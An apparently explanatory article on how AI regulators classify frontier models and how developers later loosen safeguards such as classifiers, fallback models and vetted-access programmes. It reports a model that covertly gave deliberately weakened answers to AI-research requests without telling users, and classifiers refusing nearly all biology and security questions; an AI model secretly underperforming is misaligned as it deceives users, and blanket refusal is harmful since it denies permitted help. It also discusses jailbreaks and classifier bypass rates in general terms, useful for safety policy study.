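# Safeguard rollback after an AI model receives a lighter regulatory designation

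## Lighter designations, safeguards and release modes

Laws on advanced AI models tend to sort the models into classes and place more duties on developers of the more dangerous ones. A *designation* is the classification, made by a regulator or set by statute, that determines a developer's duties. A *lighter designation* gives the developer fewer duties than the model's capabilities, or the computing used to develop it, would otherwise bring. A regulator might grant one because the developer filters what the model will answer or limits who may use it. A *safeguard rollback* happens when the developer later loosens the filter or widens access, which puts more of the model's dangerous capabilities within users' reach than the regulator expected.

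Safeguard rollback after a lighter designation is so far mostly a problem for hypothetical rules. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, refuses to put a model in a lighter class because of its safeguards. Lighter treatment for safeguarded models still has appeal because developers now sell the same model with different levels of protection, and it can seem odd to regulate the more and less guarded versions alike.

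### Training compute and the heavier class

Legislators in Brussels and California both chose training compute as a trigger for heavier duties. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the numerical weights that make up the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.

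The EU's AI Act has two thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one at 10^23 operations. A model above it that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose model. The Act itself sets the higher one at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so belongs to the class of models with systemic risk. The model in the example above falls just short of the higher threshold, and training it on two trillion more tokens would put it over.

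Compute has a practical advantage over capability tests because a developer plans and pays for it before training starts. The provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before the model exists. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. The threshold also becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments had urged. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still sets the presumption at 10^25.

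Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties. The European Commission lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
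- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

A developer that received a lighter designation would be exempt from these duties. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

### Safeguards and release modes

A safeguard is any measure that limits what users can get from a model. Some safeguards are built into the weights. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or use refusal training to teach the model to decline dangerous requests. Other safeguards are software that the developer runs alongside the model. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. With fallback, a blocked request goes to a less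 capable model instead of being refused. Developers also search past usage for patterns of misuse, check users' identities, and keep the weights private so that nobody else can run or alter the model.

The difference in location matters for rollback because a developer can change the surrounding software without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes in unusual detail how such software can be adjusted. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that detect cybersecurity misuse. Anthropic sets them with a "safety margin", so that they also block requests that are probably harmless, and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more ordinary coding work. Blocked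 requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to block substantially fewer harmless requests, as it announced on the page for a successor model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fewer false alarms need not mean weaker protection, since a better classifier can also reduce them. Anthropic did not have to issue a new model for either change.

Release mode is how a model reaches its users. A developer can limit access to vetted users, serve the public from its own computers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Each option gives more people access than the one before. Publishing the weights also means the developer no longer controls the software around the model, so whoever downloads them decides whether to run a classifier.

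The number of users alone is a poor basis for ranking release modes by risk, because developers often vet users in order to give them a version with fewer safeguards. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that these trusted-access programmes may materially change a model's biological risk, while developers' evaluations have concentrated on the standard public release. A regulator that granted lighter duties for restricted access would be doing so where there is currently the least evidence.

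### Three routes to lighter duties

A developer who wants fewer duties can argue from capability, safeguards or release mode. The capability argument is that the model cannot do dangerous things, even if its training compute suggests it could. The safeguard argument is that the model can do them, but users cannot get it to. The release argument is that only a few trustworthy people can use the model, or that nobody outside the company has the weights.

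Only the safeguard and release arguments can fail because of a later decision about deployment. For example, if a regulator finds that a model cannot help design a weapon, switching off the model's filters makes that finding false only when the regulator relied on them to reach it.

The line between capability and safeguards is less clear in practice. Most people consider filtering the training data a safeguard, but it works by making the model less capable, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts a provider may present about capability. Capability can also rise after a designation, through further training or new tools, so a finding about capability can go out of date. It can also have been wrong from the start. But it does not depend on the developer keeping a particular filter running.

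### How lawmakers have treated safeguards

Article 52 of the AI Act allows a lighter designation. A provider whose model meets the systemic-risk test may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics" (European Commission, *Article 52*). In paragraphs 33 to 40 of its guidelines, the Commission interprets this wording as excluding safeguards, although the wording itself does not exclude them.

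A provider can challenge the presumption with arguments about the model's capabilities. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores (actual or forecast), the model's architecture and size, its training methods and the tools it is likely to use. The arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The standard changes over time, because "the most advanced models" means the most advanced at the time of notification. The heavier duties still apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission agrees, those duties stop applying from the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the underlying facts change substantially.

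Paragraph 40 covers a provider who admits that its model has high-impact capabilities but argues that the model is safe anyway. The Commission does not consider mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" suitable grounds for leaving the class, because the model still poses the risks and someone must keep assessing and mitigating them. The provider can count the same mitigations towards its duty to reduce risk once it is inside the class.

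Disregarding safeguards when classifying a model seems right, because the duty to test safeguards applies only to the heavier class. If a model could leave that class because of its safeguards, its provider would no longer have to check that they still worked. The drawback is that a developer who invests heavily in safeguards gets no relief at classification, only easier compliance afterwards. The rule also comes from guidelines that do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of Article 52.

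US Executive Order 14110 had a category of "dual-use foundation models", broadly those that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. A model stayed in the category even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against those uses. President Biden issued the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have created a lighter designation in the full sense. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with comparable performance. Under the 16 April 2024 version, a developer could decide for itself that such a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", but then had to certify the basis for the decision under penalty of perjury. For an exempt model, the developer did not need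 the bill's written safety protocol, full-shutdown capability or annual certification.

To claim the exemption, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, such as the ability to enable a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. The assessment had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications. The bill's definition of a modification included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse", so the developer had to consider what the model could do without its safeguards. The developer could claim the exemption before training if the model was going to be weaker than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or than another exempt model. Otherwise, it could claim the exemption after training and testing the model.

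The bill also dealt with exemptions that proved wrong. A developer that had made an honest mistake before training remained in compliance if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. If the exemption was unreasonable, the full duties had applied throughout. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a weakness in its testing, and a risk was foreseeable if a comparable developer or an official standards body had identified it by the time of release. The 30-day limit looks too short, because many capabilities come to light only after the public has used a model for some months, and the section had no procedure for reporting an honest error discovered that late.

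An earlier draft of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, called the exemption a "positive safety determination". The Senate passed the bill with the exemption on 21 May 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). On 5 June the California Legislature relaxed the test to "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than practical certainty, and limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Amendments proposed in a California State Assembly committee then removed the exemption. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

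The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving the rules for classifying systemic-risk models in Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. However, the Omnibus added a ban whose scope depends partly on safeguards. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. If a system is not intended to produce such material but foreseeably could, the ban applies only if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Examples in the recitals include refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Avoiding the ban resembles receiving a lighter designation in that the provider's legal position depends on safeguards the provider controls, but a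 system outside the ban keeps whatever class it had.

### The model or the version on sale

The ban applies to an AI *system*, the finished product with its filters and interface, while the systemic-risk class applies to the underlying *model*. Much of the disagreement over whether safeguards should count is about which of the two a regulator is classifying.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that only Fable 5 has the safety classifiers. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled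 human experts. It says Fable 5 offers no unique offensive capability because of its safeguards.

No regulator gave Fable 5 a lighter designation, and the export controls that the US government imposed for part of June covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The pair only resembles the case at issue here, but it shows what the rules would have to decide. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run, and treats everything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would then almost certainly be one model with one classification, and the statement that Fable 5 lacks offensive capability would be an argument about mitigations, which paragraph 40 rules out. SB 1047 led to a similar result by treating a model combined with other software as a "derivative" of the original and allowing only originals to be exempt.

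A regulator could instead classify each version on sale, with Fable 5 in a lighter class than Mythos 5. Each class would then match what an ordinary user of that version can do, and developers would have a reason to build strong safeguards. But anyone who stole the weights would get the same model either way. And the two products would differ in law only because of classifiers and a list of approved customers, which Anthropic can change without training a new model.

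## What counts as a safeguard rollback

During 2026 Anthropic changed the classifiers on its Fable models and the list of customers approved for the less guarded Mythos models. Many of these changes are probably harmless, and some improve the product for users without reducing safety. A rule against rollback therefore has to prohibit dangerous changes without prohibiting every filter update.

A safeguard rollback is a change the developer makes after designation that leaves users with more access to dangerous capability than the regulator relied on. The developer need not intend that result, so it counts as a rollback whether an engineer switches off a filter by accident or a manager does it to please customers.

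To identify a rollback, the regulator compares the current safeguards with those in place on the date of designation, not with those in the previous version of the product. Otherwise a developer could loosen a filter in ten small steps, none of which would look serious by itself. The comparison also requires a specific record. Almost any later filter would fit the description "has a biology filter", but if the regulator recorded that the filter missed no more than 1% of a set of harmful test requests, it could repeat the test later.

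Some serious failures fall outside the definition, including one described in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. No regulator had given these models a lighter designation. Even if one had, this would not have been a rollback, because the gap had existed since Anthropic first deployed the safeguards. The regulator would have relied on a false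 description from the start, so a ban on later changes would not have helped.

### Recalibration, erosion and capability growth

A filter's false positives are the harmless requests it blocks, and its false negatives, or misses, are the harmful requests it lets through. *Recalibration* reduces false positives without increasing misses, so users get help with more harmless requests without gaining more access to the model's dangerous capabilities.

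Regulators should generally welcome recalibration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Fable 5 launched, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A filter that broad blocks doctors and students along with everyone else. If the law treated every reduction in blocking as a rollback, developers could not correct an over-cautious filter and would have a reason to launch with the weakest one they could defend.

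*Erosion* happens when the safeguard stays the same but attackers get better at evading it. They usually use a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that were probably harmless, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but thought that making any model immune was probably impossible. If someone published a universal jailbreak, the public would have much more access to the model's dangerous capabilities even though the developer had changed nothing.

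With *capability growth*, the filter stays the same but the model behind it gets stronger. A filter that misses one harmful request in a hundred allows more damage if the model answers that request better. For example, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of Fable 5's successor, reports that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 in tests on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept the same safeguards because it judged the new model still short of the next risk tier in its own safety policy. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objects that this judgement relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of it.

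Rollback, erosion and capability growth can all expose the public to the same harm, so a regulator should track all three, but they need different rules. A developer chooses to roll back a safeguard, so the law can require it to get permission first. It also chooses to train a stronger model, and the sensible response is to check whether the old filter is still good enough. Erosion begins when an outsider finds a new technique, so the developer cannot ask permission for it and can only look for such techniques and repair the filter. If the law counted erosion as rollback, a developer would be in breach whenever somebody found a jailbreak, and it would have less reason to look for them. Under a definition that excludes erosion, however, a developer could leave a known jailbreak unrepaired without rolling anything back, so a lighter designation would need a separate duty to repair.

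### Forms of rollback

The most direct way to roll back a safeguard is to change the filter, a classifier that in effect scores how dangerous each request looks and blocks those above a threshold. The developer can take a subject off the list of things the filter should block, which is a rollback only if the subject included something dangerous. The developer can also keep the list and raise the threshold. If the classifier is otherwise unchanged, a higher threshold never reduces the number of dangerous requests it misses and usually increases it.

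It can be hard to tell a safeguard rollback from an improvement in accuracy, as Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter shows. In Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, and as a precaution it also blocked many requests for easier ones. Fable 5.1 lets users look for flaws, though Anthropic still sends requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to its weaker Opus models. Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding product. In the same announcement, it also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but acknowledges that part of the drop comes from allowing a task it used to restrict. That part cannot count as better accuracy, because Anthropic changed what the filter is meant to block.

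Anthropic might reply that finding flaws had become less dangerous because other models could now do it. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks is based on this idea and measures what an attacker gains beyond the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell vulnerability, a flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The principle seems right, but the Fable 5.1 announcement does not compare the flaws that model can find with those its rivals can. When a model receives a lighter designation, the regulator should decide whether other tools can now do the same things, but no lighter designation was involved here.

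Changing the fallback model can have a similar effect even if the filter stays the same. At Fable 5's launch, blocked science questions went to Claude Opus 4.8. By August, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5, a newer model in the same line. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's biological capability, which matters if a user is trying to get that capability. But blocked users still get an answer, and its quality depends on the fallback model. A regulator that relied on a particular fallback model would need to know if it was replaced.

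Developers can also weaken the checks on who uses the model. If opening an account becomes easier, banned users can return, and an attacker can spread suspicious requests over many accounts. Anthropic reports that people who copy a model's capabilities by collecting its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. A developer may instead keep the checks but approve more people for a less filtered version.

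Adding tools to a model is harder to classify. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 used open-source software to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. Nearly 50% of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. The model would presumably have done worse without the software. Adding such tools is a rollback if the regulator gave the model a lighter designation partly because users could not connect it to them. If the regulator never considered tools, adding them is closer to capability growth, and the designation should be reviewed for that reason.

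Shorter data retention can weaken safeguards without changing the answer to any single request, because some misuse becomes visible only when the developer looks back over many conversations. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default retention period for Mythos models. Anthropic is building a system that stores the records with the customer and runs automated monitoring there. As an interim measure, it allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. The classifiers still worked in real time, but Anthropic would have been less likely to catch and ban a patient attacker among those customers. A regulator that had relied on retrospective monitoring should count such a gap as a rollback, even if it is temporary.

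Publishing the weights is the most extreme form, because it ends the developer's control over filters, account checks and monitoring all at once.

### The August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 7 August 2026, two months after releasing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing across the company's products. Fable 5 had not received a lighter regulatory designation, so the update could at most resemble a safeguard rollback. It is still the best-documented case of a developer relaxing a filter on a model it considers dangerous without one.

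In the June system card, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In its August post, Anthropic added that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

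Biology requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Just before the harmful end are dual-use requests, which could serve either medicine or a weapons programme. Anthropic wants to block both the dual-use and the harmful requests. Because a classifier sometimes misclassifies requests, Anthropic adds a safety margin by also blocking the harmless requests closest to the dual-use ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that shifts the boundary only slightly gives the attacker nothing dangerous.

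At launch, the margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology. Anthropic accepted this because it estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. This moved the boundary closer to dual-use content, so Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

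Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Its post does not report how often either classifier misses such content, how many requests were tested, or how the two classifiers compare in resisting jailbreaks.

Those omissions matter because narrowing a margin can let more harmful requests through. In June, Anthropic explained that a larger margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers meant fewer missed harmful requests. If the same holds for biology, a smaller margin means more misses, unless the classifier has also become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as Anthropic says it has. The published figures do not show whether that improvement is enough to offset the smaller margin.

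The change was probably a recalibration, because the named beneficiaries were patients, students and clinicians, and the most worrying research topics stayed blocked. Anthropic had also said in the launch announcement that it aimed to reduce false positives as it refined the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls the update "a rewrite, not a removal", which fits the available facts better than the article's headline does. But a plausible description would not be enough for a regulator that had reduced Anthropic's duties because of the original filter.

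### Why the fallback rate cannot settle the matter

In this invented example, users send 1,000,000 queries, of which 100 are harmful. The old classifier causes 200,000 fallbacks and misses one harmful query. The new one causes 30,000 fallbacks, 85% fewer. The table compares a version of the new classifier that protects as well as the old one with a version that protects much worse.

| Invented example | Old classifier | New, equal protection | New, weaker protection |
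|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 200,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmless queries blocked | 199,901 | 29,901 | 29,910 |
| Harmful queries blocked | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmful queries missed | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| False-positive rate | 19.99% | 2.99% | 2.99% |
| Miss rate | 1% | 1% | 10% |

The weaker version lets through ten times as many harmful queries, yet the number of fallbacks is identical. The reason is that harmful queries are so rare. Let *B* be the number of harmless queries and *H* the number of harmful ones. If the classifier blocks a share *f* of the harmless queries and misses a share *m* of the harmful ones, then:

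fallbacks = *f* × *B* + (1 − *m*) × *H*

Here *B* is 999,900 and *H* is 100, so the miss rate can change the total by at most 100. If the new classifier blocked the same 29,901 harmless queries but missed all 100 harmful ones, fallbacks would drop by 85.05%, and the developer could still truthfully report "about 85%".

The difference between a 1% and a 10% miss rate is larger than it looks, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would get at least one harmful query past a classifier that misses 1% about 10% of the time, and past one that misses 10% about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated blocks may draw attention to an account. Even so, a seemingly small increase in the miss rate can make a filter much less of an obstacle to a determined attacker.

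The meaning of the 85% figure also depends on which fallbacks the developer counts. The August post applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be roughly true if such requests caused nearly all the fallbacks, which is plausible. But only the first count could include dual-use requests that the classifier used to block and now lets through, because the second is limited to harmless requests.

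A regulator trying to distinguish recalibration from rollback would therefore need at least the following:

- **The miss rates of the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, for each dangerous subject.** An overall average could hide a sharp decline in virology, for example. The test also has to be large enough. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests would get through 300 of them without a single miss about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 50 requests proves little.
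- **The same comparison for disguised requests.** Serious attackers try to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and a classifier can do well on blunt requests and badly on these. The regulator should also know how long skilled testers needed to find a jailbreak for each version.
- **A list of subjects that moved from blocked to allowed.** Requests on these subjects no longer count as misses, so a miss rate calculated under the new rules would ignore them.
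- **The value of a missed answer to an attacker, compared with the fallback model's answer.** Ten misses matter less if the fallback model would have given much the same help.
- **An estimate of the number of harmful requests in real use.** The expected number of misses is *m* × *H*, and *H* could grow if the product becomes more popular or if attackers hear that the filter has changed. The developer would have to sample the conversations that the classifier allowed, since the blocked ones contain no misses.

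The regulator can also use the false-positive rate to see what ordinary users gain from the change. This matters if the miss rate has risen slightly and someone has to decide whether that gain is worth the extra misses.

### Adding vetted users

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is another difficult case for the definition, because Anthropic can expand it without changing the public filter. The programme gives approved life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards loose enough for professional research and the other safeguards still in place. This access includes capabilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous for the public. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and plans to open the programme to the wider life sciences community.

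Giving selected users access to a less filtered version of a model may be a safeguard rollback, depending on what the regulator relied on when it granted the lighter designation. If it relied on the public version's strict filter, and nobody had mentioned a less filtered version, giving even one participant access would be a rollback. If it relied on an admission standard, such as proof that each participant works at an institution with adequate biosafety controls, the developer could add participants who meet the standard, but lowering the standard would be a rollback. If it relied on a limit of 50 organisations, admitting a 51st would be a rollback, however trustworthy that organisation was.

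An admission standard is probably not enough without a limit on how many organisations are admitted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one approved organisation in 1,000 will misuse its access or let somebody else do so. The chance of at least one such case is about 1% with 10 organisations and about 63% with 1,000, even if the vetting is equally good. A limit would keep out scientists who would do useful work, but the regulator could raise it once the first participants had a track record.

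Vetting is also hard to do well. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases Anthropic disclosed in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, so a scientific career does not rule out misuse. The contractors whose conversations bypassed the biology classifiers had passed checks by outside vendors, but Constantin reports that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers only selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements and reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things. That seems a better start than checking individual credentials, although a regulator would still want to know who inside each institution can log in.

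Access to Mythos models has grown through several such decisions. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invited security teams to apply for three tiers of access, with fewer blocking classifiers, to models including Mythos 5.1. By the time of Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply too. None of this followed a lighter designation, and each expansion may have been reasonable. But if a regulator had reduced Anthropic's duties in June because only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, it would have to compare the later programmes with that group. It should then find a rollback, even if every organisation admitted since had passed the same checks.

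## Whether a lighter designation makes rollback more likely

Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filter and admitted more customers to its Mythos models although no regulator had given it a lighter designation. Developers evidently have other reasons to loosen safeguards. The worry is that a lighter designation would add to those reasons or remove a constraint on the developer.

The argument has four premises:

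1. Safeguards cost the developer money or users.
2. The developer can loosen them quickly.
3. Once the regulator has granted the lighter designation, the developer keeps the benefit whether or not it keeps the safeguards.
4. Nobody outside the company is likely to notice the loosening.

If all four are true, a developer could build strong safeguards, obtain the lighter designation, and then drop the safeguards and pocket the saving.

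Cost and speed are much the same whatever class the model is in, so the designation affects rollback mainly through the other two premises. It rewards the developer for having safeguards at one point in time, and it removes duties, such as testing the model and reporting incidents, that would have helped a regulator see the safeguards weaken. It may also change which developers have strong safeguards to begin with, because a company that would otherwise have launched with a weak filter might build a strong one to qualify. The public benefits while the strong filter stays in place, but such a company has less reason of its own to keep it than one that always wanted it.

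### The case for and against each premise

Companies' own statements support the premise that safeguards have drawbacks for them. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many other users, according to PhilSTAR Life's *OpenAI to allow erotica on ChatGPT for verified adults* (2025). A safeguard can also provoke strong objections when it affects very few requests. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests it identified as work on developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers, developers and policy experts were attacking the policy within hours. Much of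 the anger was about the secrecy, but Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected to the restriction itself because he thought it would slow research.

Anthropic's experience with an earlier set of safeguards, called ASL-3, counts against the idea that a lighter designation makes rollback more likely. Anthropic activated these safeguards, which include classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. When it announced version 3.0 of its safety policy the following February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The statement is credible because Anthropic also explained in the announcement why other commitments had become too hard to keep. Still, a developer may well want to save even a reasonable cost if it loses nothing by doing so. Anthropic also warned that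 the safeguards needed for more capable models might not be as affordable.

Developers can also reduce the cost honestly, by making their filters more accurate. After the August update to Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic had much less to gain from weakening that filter further. Accuracy helps less with dual-use requests. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Even a precise filter will lose the developer some legitimate customers if it blocks such work. The premise about cost therefore seems most plausible for crude new filters and for filters on professional science.

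A developer can alter a safeguard quickly when its users are angry. By the day after Fable 5's release, Anthropic had apologised for the hidden restriction and decided to make it visible. According to details Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, flagged requests would now go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user would see this every time. This was not a rollback, since users working on advanced AI still could not get Fable 5's full help, and no lighter designation was involved.

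More careful changes take longer. Anthropic spent several weeks on the new biology classifier. Some companies also review changes internally. OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires a new review if a significant change means the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Such changes include publishing the model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then makes a recommendation, and top management decides.

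These delays protect the public only if the developer wants to be careful. Anthropic needed those weeks to make its filter more accurate, but it could have raised the filter's threshold without retraining. OpenAI's management can reject the advisory group's recommendation, and the company can rewrite the policy. Speed does help regulators in one way, because a developer that can loosen a filter in a day can usually restore it just as quickly. That limits the damage once somebody notices, but users keep the answers they have already received.

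The premise that the benefit outlasts the safeguards is the easiest to reject, because it assumes a badly drafted law. A legislature could make the lighter designation end when the safeguards weaken, much as an air-pollution regulator can hold a reclassified polluter to the emission limits that qualified it for the lighter class. The AI Act already does this in part through its duty to notify the Commission again after a substantial change. But such a condition has little effect if the regulator never learns of the breach or is unwilling to act on it.

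The regulator would also have to write its own conditions rather than borrow the company's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach, which it intends to keep revising. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties. A regulator that based a lighter designation on a company's voluntary policy would be relying on a text that the company openly expects to change.

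A loosened filter makes the product better for nearly everyone who runs into it, and few users will complain that a model answered their question. The backlash against Fable 5's hidden restriction is therefore weak evidence that people would notice a rollback, since the people who noticed the restriction were worse off because of it. Critics found it on the day of release in a single paragraph of a 319-page system card, and they knew about it only because Anthropic had disclosed it. Earlier in 2026, according to Goldman, developers also complained after Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, but those changes too had made the product worse, by the developers' account.

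Even the developer may miss a weakened safeguard. Anthropic took almost a year to notice that its biology classifiers were not running on its human feedback platforms. Employees are probably best placed to notice a deliberate change. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework, and Anthropic expanded its internal reporting channels in February 2026. But a manager who relaxes a filter may not be breaking any commitment, in which case employees would have no breach to report.

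### When keeping a safeguard pays

The premises can be combined into a simple condition. A developer that cares only about money keeps a safeguard when:

*c* ≤ *p*(*L* + *F*) + *r*

Here *c* is the saving from loosening the safeguard, including the revenue from users who would otherwise leave. The chance that the regulator detects the loosening is *p*. If it does, the developer loses the lighter status, which is worth *L*, and pays a fine, *F*. The developer can also expect a liability and reputational loss of *r* whether or not the regulator acts. All the amounts cover the same period and are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

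Suppose that loosening saves 20, the lighter status is worth 50, the fine is 15 and *r* is zero. The developer keeps the safeguard if 20 ≤ 65*p*, so the chance of detection must be at least 20/65, or about 0.31. If the developer also expects to lose 10 through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, its net gain from loosening is only 10, and the required chance of detection falls to 10/65, or about 0.15.

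The calculation changes a great deal if the developer keeps its lighter status even after the regulator catches it:

| What happens on detection | Chance of detection needed if *r* = 0 | Chance of detection needed if *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer loses its status and pays the fine | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Developer pays the fine but keeps its status | Impossible: even certain detection costs only 15 | 0.67 |
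| Developer keeps its status and pays nothing | Impossible | Impossible: the developer still gains 10 |

With an unconditional status, the regulator would have to raise the fine from 15 to 65 to get the same deterrence.

Whether the lighter designation makes rollback more likely also depends on what the developer would do in the heavier class. There it has no lighter status to lose, so it keeps the safeguard when *c* ≤ *qF* + *r*, where *q* is the chance of detection in that class. If the fine and *r* are the same in both classes, a conditional lighter designation deters rollback better than the heavier class does when *p*(*L* + *F*) > *qF*. With the numbers above, this holds when *p* is more than 15/65, or about 23%, of *q*. If a regulator would detect 60% of rollbacks in the heavier class, it would need to detect only about 14% in the lighter one to deter them equally well.

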